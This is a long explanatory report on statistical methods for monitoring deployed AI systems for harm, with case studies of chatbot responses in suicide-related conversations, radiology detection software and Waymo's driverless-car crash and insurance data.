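The delay before an alarm grows much more slowly than the number of indicators, so it is often worth adding an indicator that might catch a harm the others would miss. Adding noisy indicators that mostly duplicate an existing one only delays the alarm from the useful indicator.

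Some methods instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which delays alarms less when many indicators have really changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends two of them, SAFFRON and e-BH, for hospitals that monitor many measures and patient groups at once. They suit a team that can investigate ten alarms and tolerate one or two being false. A hospital that switches off the software after every alarm needs the stricter standard.

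### When no harm has appeared

A CUSUM of counts works poorly when the counts are close to zero. If confirmed harms rise from 1 to 2 a month, each month provides only 0.39 units of information, so raising an alarm takes about 12 months of data, plus the six-month outcome delay. For still rarer harms, there may be no cases to count.

An absence of cases is still evidence. If the chance of harm in each use is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, of about:

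p ≤ 3/n

If a system causes no harm in *n* uses, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/*n*, which is 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 uses. To establish that the rate is below one in a million, a company needs 3 million uses without harm. Repeated checking does not weaken this limit while the count of harms stays at zero. If the true rate is *p*, the limit is wrong only if the first 3/*p* uses cause no harm, and the chance of that is 5 per cent however often the company checks. The formula no longer applies after the first harm.

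Only uses with known outcomes count towards *n*. Suppose a company's system handles 100,000 cases a month and outcomes take six months to confirm. After seven months the company has 700,000 uses but knows the outcomes of only 100,000, so the limit is 3 in 100,000 rather than 3 in 700,000. If the company learns of only one harm in ten, the limit rises tenfold, to 30/*n*.

### Tests that remain valid at any time

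A CUSUM requires the analyst to specify how the data vary before and after a rise. *Anytime-valid* tests can avoid most of these assumptions. They keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the analyst checks the data and whenever monitoring stops. The betting test that Dai and colleagues applied to reports of harm is one example.

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this idea to the error rate of a model in use. Their method is the starting point for the two newer ones described below, and it has three steps:

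- From past cases with known outcomes, calculate an upper limit on the model's normal error rate.
- Whenever a new outcome arrives, calculate a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. This limit comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with a stated probability.
- Raise the alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

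The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two limits. The method requires independent cases and an error measure with a fixed range, such as right or wrong, but the data may otherwise change in any way. This generality makes the limits wider than those for a single test.

The method responds only to changes that make the model worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then distorted the images and tested whether the network's error rate had risen by 10 percentage points. Only one distortion, shifting the digits within the image, was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In a second test, they added three strengths of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently reduced the model's performance by more than the 5 points they allowed. A monitor that looked for any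 change in the images could have raised an alarm over harmless fog.

The basic method reacts slowly to a late change because it averages over the whole period. Suppose a company sets a limit of 4 per cent on its chatbot's rate of harmful answers, and the rate is 3 per cent for a year and then jumps to 4.5 per cent. The average since launch will not pass 4 per cent for another 24 months, even if the company knows every outcome immediately. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that goes back to Lorden, in which the company starts a new test at every step and raises the alarm when any test does. If each test has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a new one starts each month, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 months. *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) uses the same construction to detect changes in an average.

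The guarantee also holds when outcomes arrive in late batches, but the alarm cannot be raised until they do. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates this with a simpler monitor, which raised the alarm when a classifier's precision fell by more than 5 per cent. The alarm came soon after the decline began when outcomes were immediate, and several steps later when they were a week late. With a delay of a month (18 steps) or a year (219 steps), it never came within the simulation's 20 steps. The one-year result was inevitable because the delay was longer than the simulation, but the paper describes this delay as the most realistic for mental-health outcomes.

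### Monitoring without outcomes

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tried to remove the wait for outcomes by replacing true errors with predicted ones. They trained a second model to estimate how wrong the first was likely to be on each case. Using past cases with known outcomes, they chose a cut-off for the estimated error above which most cases had large true errors. They then tracked only how many new cases exceeded the cut-off, which required no further outcomes.

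The calculation assumes that false flags do not become more common. Suppose the second model used to flag 8 per cent of cases, made up of 6 per cent with large errors and 2 per cent flagged falsely. It now flags 13 per cent. If false flags are still at most 2 per cent of cases, at least 11 per cent have large errors, nearly twice as many as before. But if false flags have risen to 7 per cent, the share with large errors is still 6 per cent.

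Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption on their own test data, and it held about half the time. When it did not, false flags usually rose by less than 1 percentage point, which would seldom matter compared with a large increase in errors. The second model could still separate many of the bad cases from the good ones, even though its estimates typically explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in the errors.

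They tested the method on thousands of artificial changes to four datasets, covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. It detected 83 per cent of the changes that the same test would have detected with true outcomes, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67 per cent of those changes, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false.

Natural changes were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on 2014 census data from individual American states to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and later years. The method found 48 per cent of the harmful changes, but only 1.9 per cent of its alarms were false. The change began at case 3,300, and the alarm came at case 3,727 on average.

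A comparison with Detectron, an earlier method, shows how much the speed of detection can depend on tolerating false alarms. Detectron trains a new model to agree with the original on old data but disagree with it on new data. It treats strong disagreement as a warning. The results below come from the health dataset.

| New cases available | Harmful changes found, Detectron | False share of alarms, Detectron | Harmful changes found, Amoukou and colleagues | False share of alarms, Amoukou and colleagues |
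|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| 3,500 | 98% | 60% | 67% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

Detectron works on complete batches rather than a continuous stream, so the comparison is not entirely fair. A team that can check each alarm with little effort might still prefer Detectron.

The label-free method's guarantee covers false alarms but not missed harm. Like every monitor that uses only inputs, the method can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. False flags would not increase in that case, so the method's assumption would hold and the monitor would raise no alarm.

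### Monitoring with a few outcomes

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses both known and predicted outcomes. At each step, the monitor receives one case with a known outcome and 15 without. A second model predicts the missing outcomes, and the monitor uses PPI to correct the average error of those predictions. It then applies the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas to the corrected estimate. Because the monitor keeps receiving true outcomes, the limit on false alarms holds even if the predictions are poor.

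In the main language-model test, the researchers monitored a small model as it answered questions from public test sets. From step 200 they introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger model had failed them. In the main image test, they gradually added noise to the pictures. The table shows when the average error since the start crossed the permitted limit and when each monitor raised the alarm.

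| Test | Limit crossed | Alarm, true outcomes only | Alarm, with predictions added | Reduction in the wait after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 | 12% |
| Images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 | 20% |

A monitor that used no true outcomes never raised the alarm in the image test. In a second version of that test, the researchers used the image model's own confidence in place of a second model, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with step 790 using true outcomes alone.

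How much sooner the alarm comes depends on how good the predictions are. In the language-model test, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five predictors and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. These figures are for a version that uses the previous 60 steps to adjust how much weight the predictions get. With a fixed weight, the weakest predictor gave an alarm at step 528, which saved almost no time. Bad predictions can even delay the alarm, because corrected estimates can fall below 0 or above 1, which widens the confidence limits. Predictions therefore help only if they reduce the random error enough to compensate.

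Two features of the tests make the delays look shorter than they might be in practice. The 220-step delay is counted from when the average error crossed the limit, which was 80 steps after the harder questions began at step 200, so the full delay was about 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues also allowed up to a 25 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, including 20 per cent for the running estimate. According to their approximation for a simple case, reducing that 20 per cent to 1 per cent would make the delay almost three times as long.

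Predictions help when true outcomes are scarce, but they don't remove the delay when outcomes arrive late. In these tests, every step supplied a true outcome for a case from that same step. If each outcome had arrived 1,000 steps later, the language-model alarm would have come at about step 1,500 with predictions and 1,530 without. Correcting new predictions with old outcomes would avoid the wait but bring back the problem of the outdated correction, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

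Predictions shorten only the second term in the approximation for the alarm delay, which is the time spent gathering evidence. In the chatbot example, an alarm based on confirmed harms came after 6 months of waiting and 4.3 months of gathering evidence. Cutting the time spent gathering evidence by 12 to 20 per cent would save two to four weeks out of more than ten months.

### Using an indicator to trigger an audit

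A company can avoid much of this wait if experts can judge recent cases without waiting for the outcome. Reviewing enough cases every month is expensive, so one solution is a two-stage rule. A sensitive monitor tracks a cheap indicator, and when it raises an alarm, reviewers quickly audit a random sample of recent cases. The company restricts or withdraws the system only if the audit confirms the problem.

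Dolin and colleagues propose a similar sequence for hospitals. Statistical tests first check for changes in the data, a second set then checks whether the model's performance has fallen, and a final stage identifies the patients affected. They acknowledge that a shortage of known outcomes is an unsolved problem at each stage.

Take the chatbot again, with complaints whose variance is four times their mean. Suppose reviewers can recognise harmful answers, and the fault raises the share of harmful answers from 2 to 3 per cent. The two stages could work as follows:

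- Trigger: the company lowers the CUSUM threshold for complaints from 4.6 to 2.3, which allows up to one false trigger every 10 months on average. The alarm delay falls from 15 months to 7.5.
- Audit: reviewers spend two weeks checking 2,000 random conversations from the most recent weeks. The company acts if they find more than 50 harmful answers. This has about a 5 per cent chance of happening at the old rate and a 90 per cent chance at the new one.

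The company would therefore act about 8 months after the fault began if the first audit found it. One audit in ten misses the fault, and the company then has to wait for another trigger, which raises the average to about 9 months. If a false trigger occurs every 10 months and 5 per cent of the resulting audits wrongly confirm a problem, the company would act without cause about once every 200 months.

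| Rule | Months from fault to action | Conversations reviewed per month when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harms only | 10.3 | 0 |
| Complaints only | 15.0 | 0 |
| Routine random reviews only | 10.4 | 200 |
| Complaints trigger an audit | About 9 | At most 200 on average |

The third row shows a rule that spreads the same reviewing effort evenly, with 200 random reviews every month and a CUSUM of the harmful answers found. The two-stage rule is faster because it concentrates the reviews in the period when a fault is most likely. If complaints varied only as a Poisson count, the trigger would take less than two months, and the company would act after less than three.

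Under this rule, the company can avoid a mistaken withdrawal even if the relation between complaints and harm changes. If users become more willing to complain, the company pays for an unnecessary audit, finds the usual number of harmful answers and resets the CUSUM. The audit has to draw on all recent conversations, including those that nobody complained about. If reviewers looked only at the complaints, the same change in users' behaviour could distort both the CUSUM and the audit.

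The company needs enough trained people to check 2,000 conversations at short notice, since a two-month wait for staff would cancel the gain over routine reviews. The rule also can't detect a harm that never affects the indicator, except when a false trigger happens to start an audit. To cover that case, the company could add 100 routine reviews a month, which would detect the same fault in about 21 months without relying on complaints.

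## What monitoring has shown for chatbots, medical systems and automated vehicles

The invented chatbot company could audit its answers because its reviewers could read every conversation. Outsiders trying to learn whether real chatbots are becoming more dangerous can't do that, and confirmed outcomes are disputed and take a long time to arrive. For self-harm, a confirmed outcome would be a finding, such as a court's, that a chatbot contributed to someone's injury or death. Families have sued over several suicides, but a lawsuit can take years and may end in a settlement that doesn't establish whether the chatbot contributed.

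### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the trend without waiting for such findings. Their framework starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. Their main case study covers conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They treat all such conversations as exposures and count as harms those in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. This "harm" is a leading indicator, because the chatbot's answer is not itself an injury.

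No public source counts either quantity, so they built both from partial figures:

- Users: from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users who are American, they estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
- Exposure: they assumed that 0.15 per cent of those users have a relevant conversation each week, a figure OpenAI published for ChatGPT.
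- Harm: from OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60 per cent of answers were bad until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad answer | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The framework has four categories, based on whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. Here exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, a combination Mengesha and colleagues call "Mitigating", but the total number of bad answers still increased. Incident databases alone would have given a more alarming impression. Matching entries in the OECD's database of AI incidents rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general commentary, only one individual case remained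 for 2024 and three for 2025.

The researchers assumed that the true harm figures lay between half and double their estimates, and that true exposure was within a factor of 1.5 of theirs. A simulation using these ranges gave a 58.6 per cent chance of "Mitigating", 9.8 per cent of "Escalating" (harm per conversation rising too) and 31.6 per cent of "Unclassifiable". These percentages depend on the ranges, which the researchers set by judgement rather than measurement. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers. An error in exposure therefore cancels out when harm is divided by exposure, and the classification depends mainly on how far the share of bad answers fell.

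That share is the least reliable input. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the company chose its test conversations for their difficulty and that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. The trend could still be right if errors in ordinary conversations fell by the same proportion. OpenAI estimates that bad answers about suicide in real traffic fell by 65 per cent as it introduced its improved version of GPT-5, close to the assumed 60 per cent fall (from 20 to 8 per cent).

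The larger assumed fall, from 60 to 20 per cent, has less support. Clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the improved GPT-5 on difficult conversations found 52 per cent fewer bad answers, whereas a fall from 60 to 8 per cent is a reduction of 87 per cent. Slightly more than half of the estimated conversations in 2025 took place from August onwards. If the rate of bad answers fell by only 52 per cent from that month, the rate for the whole year fell by about 30 per cent instead of 45, and the number of bad answers roughly doubled. The category would stay the same, but the increase in harm would be larger.

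Annual totals also don't show changes within the year. The researchers' inputs imply roughly 145,000 conversations with a bad answer each week in July 2025 and 29,000 a week in December. The December number was about the same as in January 2024, when there were a seventh as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a rise and reversal within a period as a steady change. Here it shows an increase in total harm, even though harm had fallen by four-fifths in five months on the method's own assumptions.

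The case study does not measure whether monitoring gave an earlier warning, because it compares two complete calendar years and includes no confirmed injuries whose dates could be compared with the warning's.

### What OpenAI's crisis figures measure

OpenAI can monitor conversations week by week. In October 2025 it published the figures below for three kinds of distress. The last two rows compare undesired answers before and after the company improved GPT-5. The first of these rows covers real traffic, and the second covers an automated test on difficult conversations.

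| | Possible psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired answers, real traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Undesired answers in the automated test | 73% to 8% | 23% to 9% | 50% to 3% |

ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December 2025, according to the sources that Mengesha and colleagues used, so 0.15 per cent is almost 1.3 million people a week. This figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many were presumably suicidal before they opened the chatbot, and some may have been safer for using it. To find the share of these crises that ChatGPT caused, a researcher would have to estimate how many of these people would have been in crisis without it.

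The share can also move in the opposite direction to harm. It would rise if ChatGPT earned a reputation for responding well to people in distress and more of them confided in it, and fall if ChatGPT responded badly and they left. The share also excludes people who hide their distress.

Measurement errors matter because the events are rare. Suppose 0.10 per cent of users discuss suicidal plans in a week, and a classifier finds 90 per cent of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06 per cent of all users, the published share is 0.15 per cent, and two in five flags are false positives. If a change to the classifier doubles the false positives, the share rises to 0.21 per cent even though the number of users discussing suicidal plans has not changed. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that future figures may not be comparable with these.

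The share of undesired answers comes closer to measuring the system's own behaviour, and OpenAI can influence it directly. But even experts find the answers hard to judge, and the clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI checked its models against clinicians' opinions rather than what happened to users afterwards, so the figures can't show how many injuries the improvement prevented or how much sooner anyone learned of those that occurred.

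### Provisional labels from radiology reports

Radiology software answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a bleed in the brain. Confirming the answer may take a specialist panel, an operation or later scans. The radiologist's written report on the scan is a faster indicator. A language model can turn each report into a provisional label, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", which the hospital then compares with the software's answer.

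*Beyond FDA Clearance* (Dapamede, 2024) describes this method for two commercial products already in use, one that looks for blood clots in the lungs and one that looks for bleeding in the brain. Llama 3, an open language model run on the team's own computers, labelled reports from 8,966 lung scans and 14,637 head scans. An earlier check on 500 reports labelled by hand had found no errors in its labels for lung clots, but if 50 of those reports described a clot, the 3/*n* rule still allows a true miss rate of up to 6 per cent.

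*Real World Performance Evaluation* (Chavoshi, 2025) applied the method to 52,719 head scans from one year. Three trainee radiologists labelled 500 of them by hand, and the team used 400 of those to refine its instructions to GPT-4o. On the remaining 100, which senior radiologists had checked, the model's labels had a kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Labels from smaller models may be much less reliable. *Practical Use of LLMs to Adjudicate* (Flanders, 2025) had five small models label the same reports, then took a majority vote among them. The individual models' kappas ranged from 0.1 to 0.79.

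Even accurate labels can make the software look much worse than it is, because bleeds are rare. Suppose a group of hospitals takes 10,000 head scans a month, of which 500 show a bleed. The software detects 90 per cent of bleeds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other scans. The language model labels 95 per cent of bleeds correctly and mislabels 1 per cent of the other reports as bleeds, so its labels include 475 real bleeds and 95 false ones. The software correctly leaves most of those 95 scans unflagged, but the comparison counts each unflagged scan as a missed bleed.

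| | True share of bleeds detected | Apparent share of bleeds detected |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 76% |
| The software deteriorates | 80% | 68% |
| Mislabelled normal reports rise from 1% to 2% | 90% | 66% |

If the rate of labelling errors stays constant, the hospitals can still notice a change in the software's performance. But a new report template could double the labelling errors, which would look like a serious fault in the software. The hospitals can tell whether the labels or the software got worse by having someone read the reports wherever the two disagree. In the example, the label shows a bleed and the software does not about 138 times a month at the start, and 185 times a month after the software deteriorates.

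That rise is large enough for a CUSUM with a threshold of 4.6 to raise the alarm in about three weeks. If radiologists instead re-read 200 random scans a month, they would see about ten bleeds, of which the software would miss one before the fault and two after it. The same rule would take about a year. The method is faster because it provides far more labels, so it mainly solves a shortage of outcomes rather than a delay in getting them. These detection times are only calculated. Chavoshi and Dapamede assessed past scans, which can establish how accurate the software was but not how much sooner a live monitor would have caught a fault.

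The labels can't be more accurate than the reports. If the radiologist and the software both overlook a small bleed, they agree and nobody investigates. A radiologist who sees the software's answer first may be influenced by it, and agreement will then rise even if neither has become more accurate. Follow-up scans would reveal some of these errors, but only after the outcome delay.

A team from Baylor College of Medicine and Radiology Partners' research institute tried the method on a larger scale. They used data from 37 American practices to look for declining performance in an Aidoc product that detects bleeding in the brain (Carey, *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*). The researchers argued that conventional drift detection relies on real-time feedback, which hospitals often can't get. According to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, the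 product did well overall, but its results varied with the type of scanner, image artefacts and clinical context. A hospital that replaces its scanners could therefore see the product's accuracy change even without a software update.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes a group of models that assesses how far to trust each answer as the detection software produces it, so that a warning can come before the radiologist has written anything. This could help an individual patient immediately. But the models work from the scan alone, so their agreement cannot reveal an error they all share.

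### The dispute over statistical tests in medicine

The 2025 position paper by Dolin and colleagues argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests. It cites a review that found a plan for monitoring after deployment in only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the proposed test of performance, the hospital first chooses the largest decline it will tolerate, τ, and raises an alarm only if the data show that:

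performance before deployment − performance now > τ

If τ is 3 percentage points, a fall in accuracy from 92 to 91 per cent would not trigger the alarm, however many patients the hospital had observed. This prevents a very large hospital from reacting to changes too small to matter.

An average can also hide a change in which patients are affected by errors. Suppose software misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women, and a year later misdiagnoses 40 of 1,000 men and 160 of 1,000 women. Its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a second test, which checks whether the relationship between patients' characteristics and the software's errors has changed.

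They consider three rival approaches, and the arguments for these below are as they describe them:

| Approach | Argument for it | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning, which updates the software as new data arrive | It can adapt immediately instead of only raising an alarm | It needs frequent true outcomes, and a constantly changing product is hard to audit |
| Bayesian change-point detection, which calculates the probability that a change has occurred | It expresses uncertainty directly and updates efficiently | It relies on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify |
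| Conformal methods, which check whether new cases look as if they came from the same source as old ones | They need few assumptions about the form of the data | Patients' data are often correlated, and the alarm doesn't identify the cause |

Dolin and colleagues conclude that hypothesis testing is the most robust of the four methods, but they base this on the methods' properties, not on a hospital trial. Their strongest objection to continual learning is that it needs true outcomes after deployment, but the performance tests they propose need them too. Where those outcomes are scarce, they suggest early substitutes, such as readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome, but concede that these may become less reliable over time. They also leave out language models, so their paper has no ready-made test for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

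Regulators have asked for monitoring without specifying how to do it. The FDA's guidance on medical software encourages statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models require companies to collect and analyse data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies a method of analysis. Santoro (2026) observes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that US federal rules on healthcare AI mainly require disclosure, and that the federal health department has proposed removing some of those disclosure requirements.

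Santoro also notes that no major regulator has a method for turning counts of adverse events into rates, because there is no agreed measure of exposure. Suppose a hospital records 30 adverse events in a year:

| Possible denominator | Number in the year | Adverse events per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every output from an AI model | 1,000,000 | 0.03 |
| Every decision in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation | 50,000 | 0.6 |
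| Every patient visit during which an AI system was active | 10,000 | 3 |

If an update makes the software produce twice as many background predictions, the rate of adverse events per prediction halves, although no patient is safer. Santoro regards the number of decisions involving AI as measurable in principle, but most health records do not mark which decisions those are. Even an accurate rate would not show that AI caused the adverse events. Showing that would require a comparison with similar patients treated without AI.

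### Minor and serious crashes

Miles driven are the obvious denominator for automated cars' crash rates. The main regulator, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, already requires operators to report crashes, including minor ones. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers. The figures below cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The last column gives the approximate crash counts implied by Waymo's published rates and reductions.

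| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 |

Serious-injury crashes involving automated vehicles are slow to show up in the data because they are rare and take time to classify. Waymo requests the police report to classify one, and if the report hasn't arrived by the next update, the company lists the severity as unknown. Crashes with any injury are about 60 times as common and enter the data from the operator's first report, so they can serve as a leading indicator of serious-injury crashes.

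Monitoring injury crashes could reveal a faulty update years sooner than monitoring only serious-injury crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the cars drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At the average rates above, they would have about 11 injury crashes a month and one serious-injury crash every five or six months. If a faulty update doubled both rates, a CUSUM of injury crashes with a threshold of 4.6 would raise the alarm in slightly more than a month, while a CUSUM of serious-injury crashes with the same threshold would take more than five years. Both figures exclude reporting delays.

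Waymo's expansion to Atlanta is a real example of a common outcome giving an earlier answer than a rare one, though the evidence is of safety rather than harm. Waymo reported in June 2026 that after 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the human crash rate would have a 30 per cent chance of having none. Even with no serious crashes, Waymo would need about 13.5 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower than the human one. Injury crashes therefore gave a clear answer in at most two-fifths of the distance. This is the closest any of the evidence comes to measuring how much sooner a leading indicator gives an answer, though it measures distance rather than time.

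Injury crashes can be used to estimate serious ones only if the ratio between them is known, and the human ratio does not seem to apply to Waymo. In the human benchmark, about one in 18 injury crashes causes a serious injury. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 serious ones, but Waymo had 3. An estimate based on airbag crashes is almost the same. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance, though the two datasets define injury slightly differently. Waymo may be avoiding the more severe types of crash. Compared with the benchmark, its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

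The comparison with people also depends on estimates. An estimated 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the benchmark to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The company also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. It publishes the crash identifiers and mileage so that others can repeat the analysis, and journals have reviewed its methods. Still, Waymo chose the methods and has a commercial interest in the result.

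An outsider who counted every crash report would get a poor measure of harm. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, the vehicles' speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

### Traffic conflicts

A *traffic conflict* is a near miss on the road, in which two road users would have collided if neither had braked or swerved. Engineers often define one by the time to collision, for example less than 1.5 seconds at current speeds. An automated car's sensors can record conflicts as they happen, and there are many more conflicts than crashes. Whether they predict crashes depends on a simple relation:

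crashes = conflicts × chance that a conflict becomes a crash

Suppose human drivers have 1,000 conflicts per million miles and one in 300 ends in a crash, while an automated car has 2,000 and one in 3,000 ends in a crash. The automated car has twice as many conflicts but a fifth as many crashes (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.33), perhaps because it reacts faster when another driver cuts in. An analyst who applied the human ratio of crashes to conflicts to the automated car would predict ten times as many crashes as it has.

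The ratio has to come from the automated cars themselves, because ratios from human driving may not apply to them. Even the ratio between two kinds of crash did not carry over from human drivers to automated cars, which had 3 serious crashes rather than the predicted 10. Waymo's downloadable data include crashes and mileage but not conflicts, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio.

An early Waymo analysis, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), partly linked conflicts to crashes by defining the most severe events as those in which an airbag deployed or would have been expected to. Such severity estimates can make near misses more informative, but only if they are accurate. Only eight events fell into this category, too few to test whether the estimates predict later crashes. All eight involved a mistake or a broken traffic rule by a human road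 user, so the number of conflicts also depends on how other people drive.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims record harm that somebody wants compensation for. In 2023, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers in the same postal areas. According to Insurance Journal (2023), they argued that claims are more complete than police records because people report them more often and under more consistent standards. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 property claims per million miles for human drivers.

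A second study covered 25.3 million miles. Human Progress' *Waymo Is Safer than Even the Most Advanced Human-Driven Vehicles* reproduces the company's summary of the counts:

| | Waymo claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo (2024) reported reductions of 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for injury compared with human drivers in newer cars, which are a stricter benchmark because they have features such as automatic emergency braking.

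Insurance claims take time to settle. After someone reports the damage, the insurer estimates the cost and investigators establish who was at fault. An injured person may need months of treatment before anyone knows the full cost. The number of claims can also rise as late ones arrive and fall as insurers close others without paying. Both of Waymo's injury claims, against an expected 26, were still open when the study appeared. If both had closed without payment, the reduction would have become 100 per cent, and two more late claims would have made it 85 per cent. Chance adds further uncertainty because there were only two claims. Even if the expected 26 is exactly right, a 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from about 72 to 99 per cent.

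A new claim can be a leading indicator of a settled one, but the two studies compared totals and did not measure how much sooner new claims would have revealed a problem. Analysts also have to compare claims of the same age. Comparing recent claims against Waymo with fully developed claims against human drivers would make Waymo look safer than it is, unless the analyst corrected for claims still to come.

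*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the first study for relying on estimated mileage for human drivers. That estimate would have to be far too low to explain the result. If people had driven 25 per cent further than estimated, the human rate for property claims would fall from 3.26 to 2.61, and Waymo's reduction would be 70 per cent instead of 76.

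Liability claims also cover only damage for which Waymo might have to pay, whereas the crash data include collisions that another driver caused. Waymo supplied its own claims and Swiss Re supplied the comparison. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the second study as an unpaid partnership, but Waymo benefits from evidence that its cars are safe, and Swiss Re could gain business from insuring automated vehicles.

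### Why vehicle monitoring is further along

| | Chatbots and self-harm | Radiology software | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow outcome | A finding that a chatbot contributed to an injury or death | The patient's true condition | Serious injuries and settled claims |
| Fast indicator | Signs of crisis and bad answers in conversations | Labels from radiologists' reports | Minor crashes, new claims and conflicts |
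| Method that links them | None yet; researchers estimate bad answers, not injuries | Comparison of labels with the software's answers, checked by hand on a sample | Rates per mile, compared with human drivers |
| Exposure | Companies know it; outsiders estimate it | Hospitals can count scans; regulators have no agreed measure | Miles, published by city |
| Stability of the indicator | Changes with the model, its users and the classifier | Changes with report style, scanners and reliance on the software | Definitions are fairly stable; the ratio of minor to serious crashes may change |
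| Time saved | Not measured | Not measured; weeks instead of a year in the invented example | Not measured in months; years by calculation |

How reliably the outcome can be established probably explains most of the difference. A collision has a time and a place, and it leaves damage that several parties can inspect. Investigators may dispute who was at fault, but they rarely dispute that the car was present. For a suicide, the central question is whether the person would have died without the chatbot, and investigators may be unable to answer it even with a complete transcript. Radiology falls in between, because a patient either had a bleed or did not, but hospitals reliably establish which for only some patients.

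OpenAI knows how many conversations take place on ChatGPT, so it could provide the missing exposure data by publishing the number each month, much as Waymo publishes its mileage. Outsiders could then calculate rates without estimating usage from web traffic. They would still lack the confirmed outcomes needed to establish how many crisis conversations or bad answers correspond to one injury.

The definitions used to monitor automated cars are also fairly stable, partly because one regulator sets the reporting rules. An airbag deployment, for example, means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2024. OpenAI, by contrast, decides for itself what counts as a sign of suicidal intent and expects to keep refining the definition. Refinement may make new figures more accurate, but it also makes them harder to compare with old ones unless the company recalculates the old figures.

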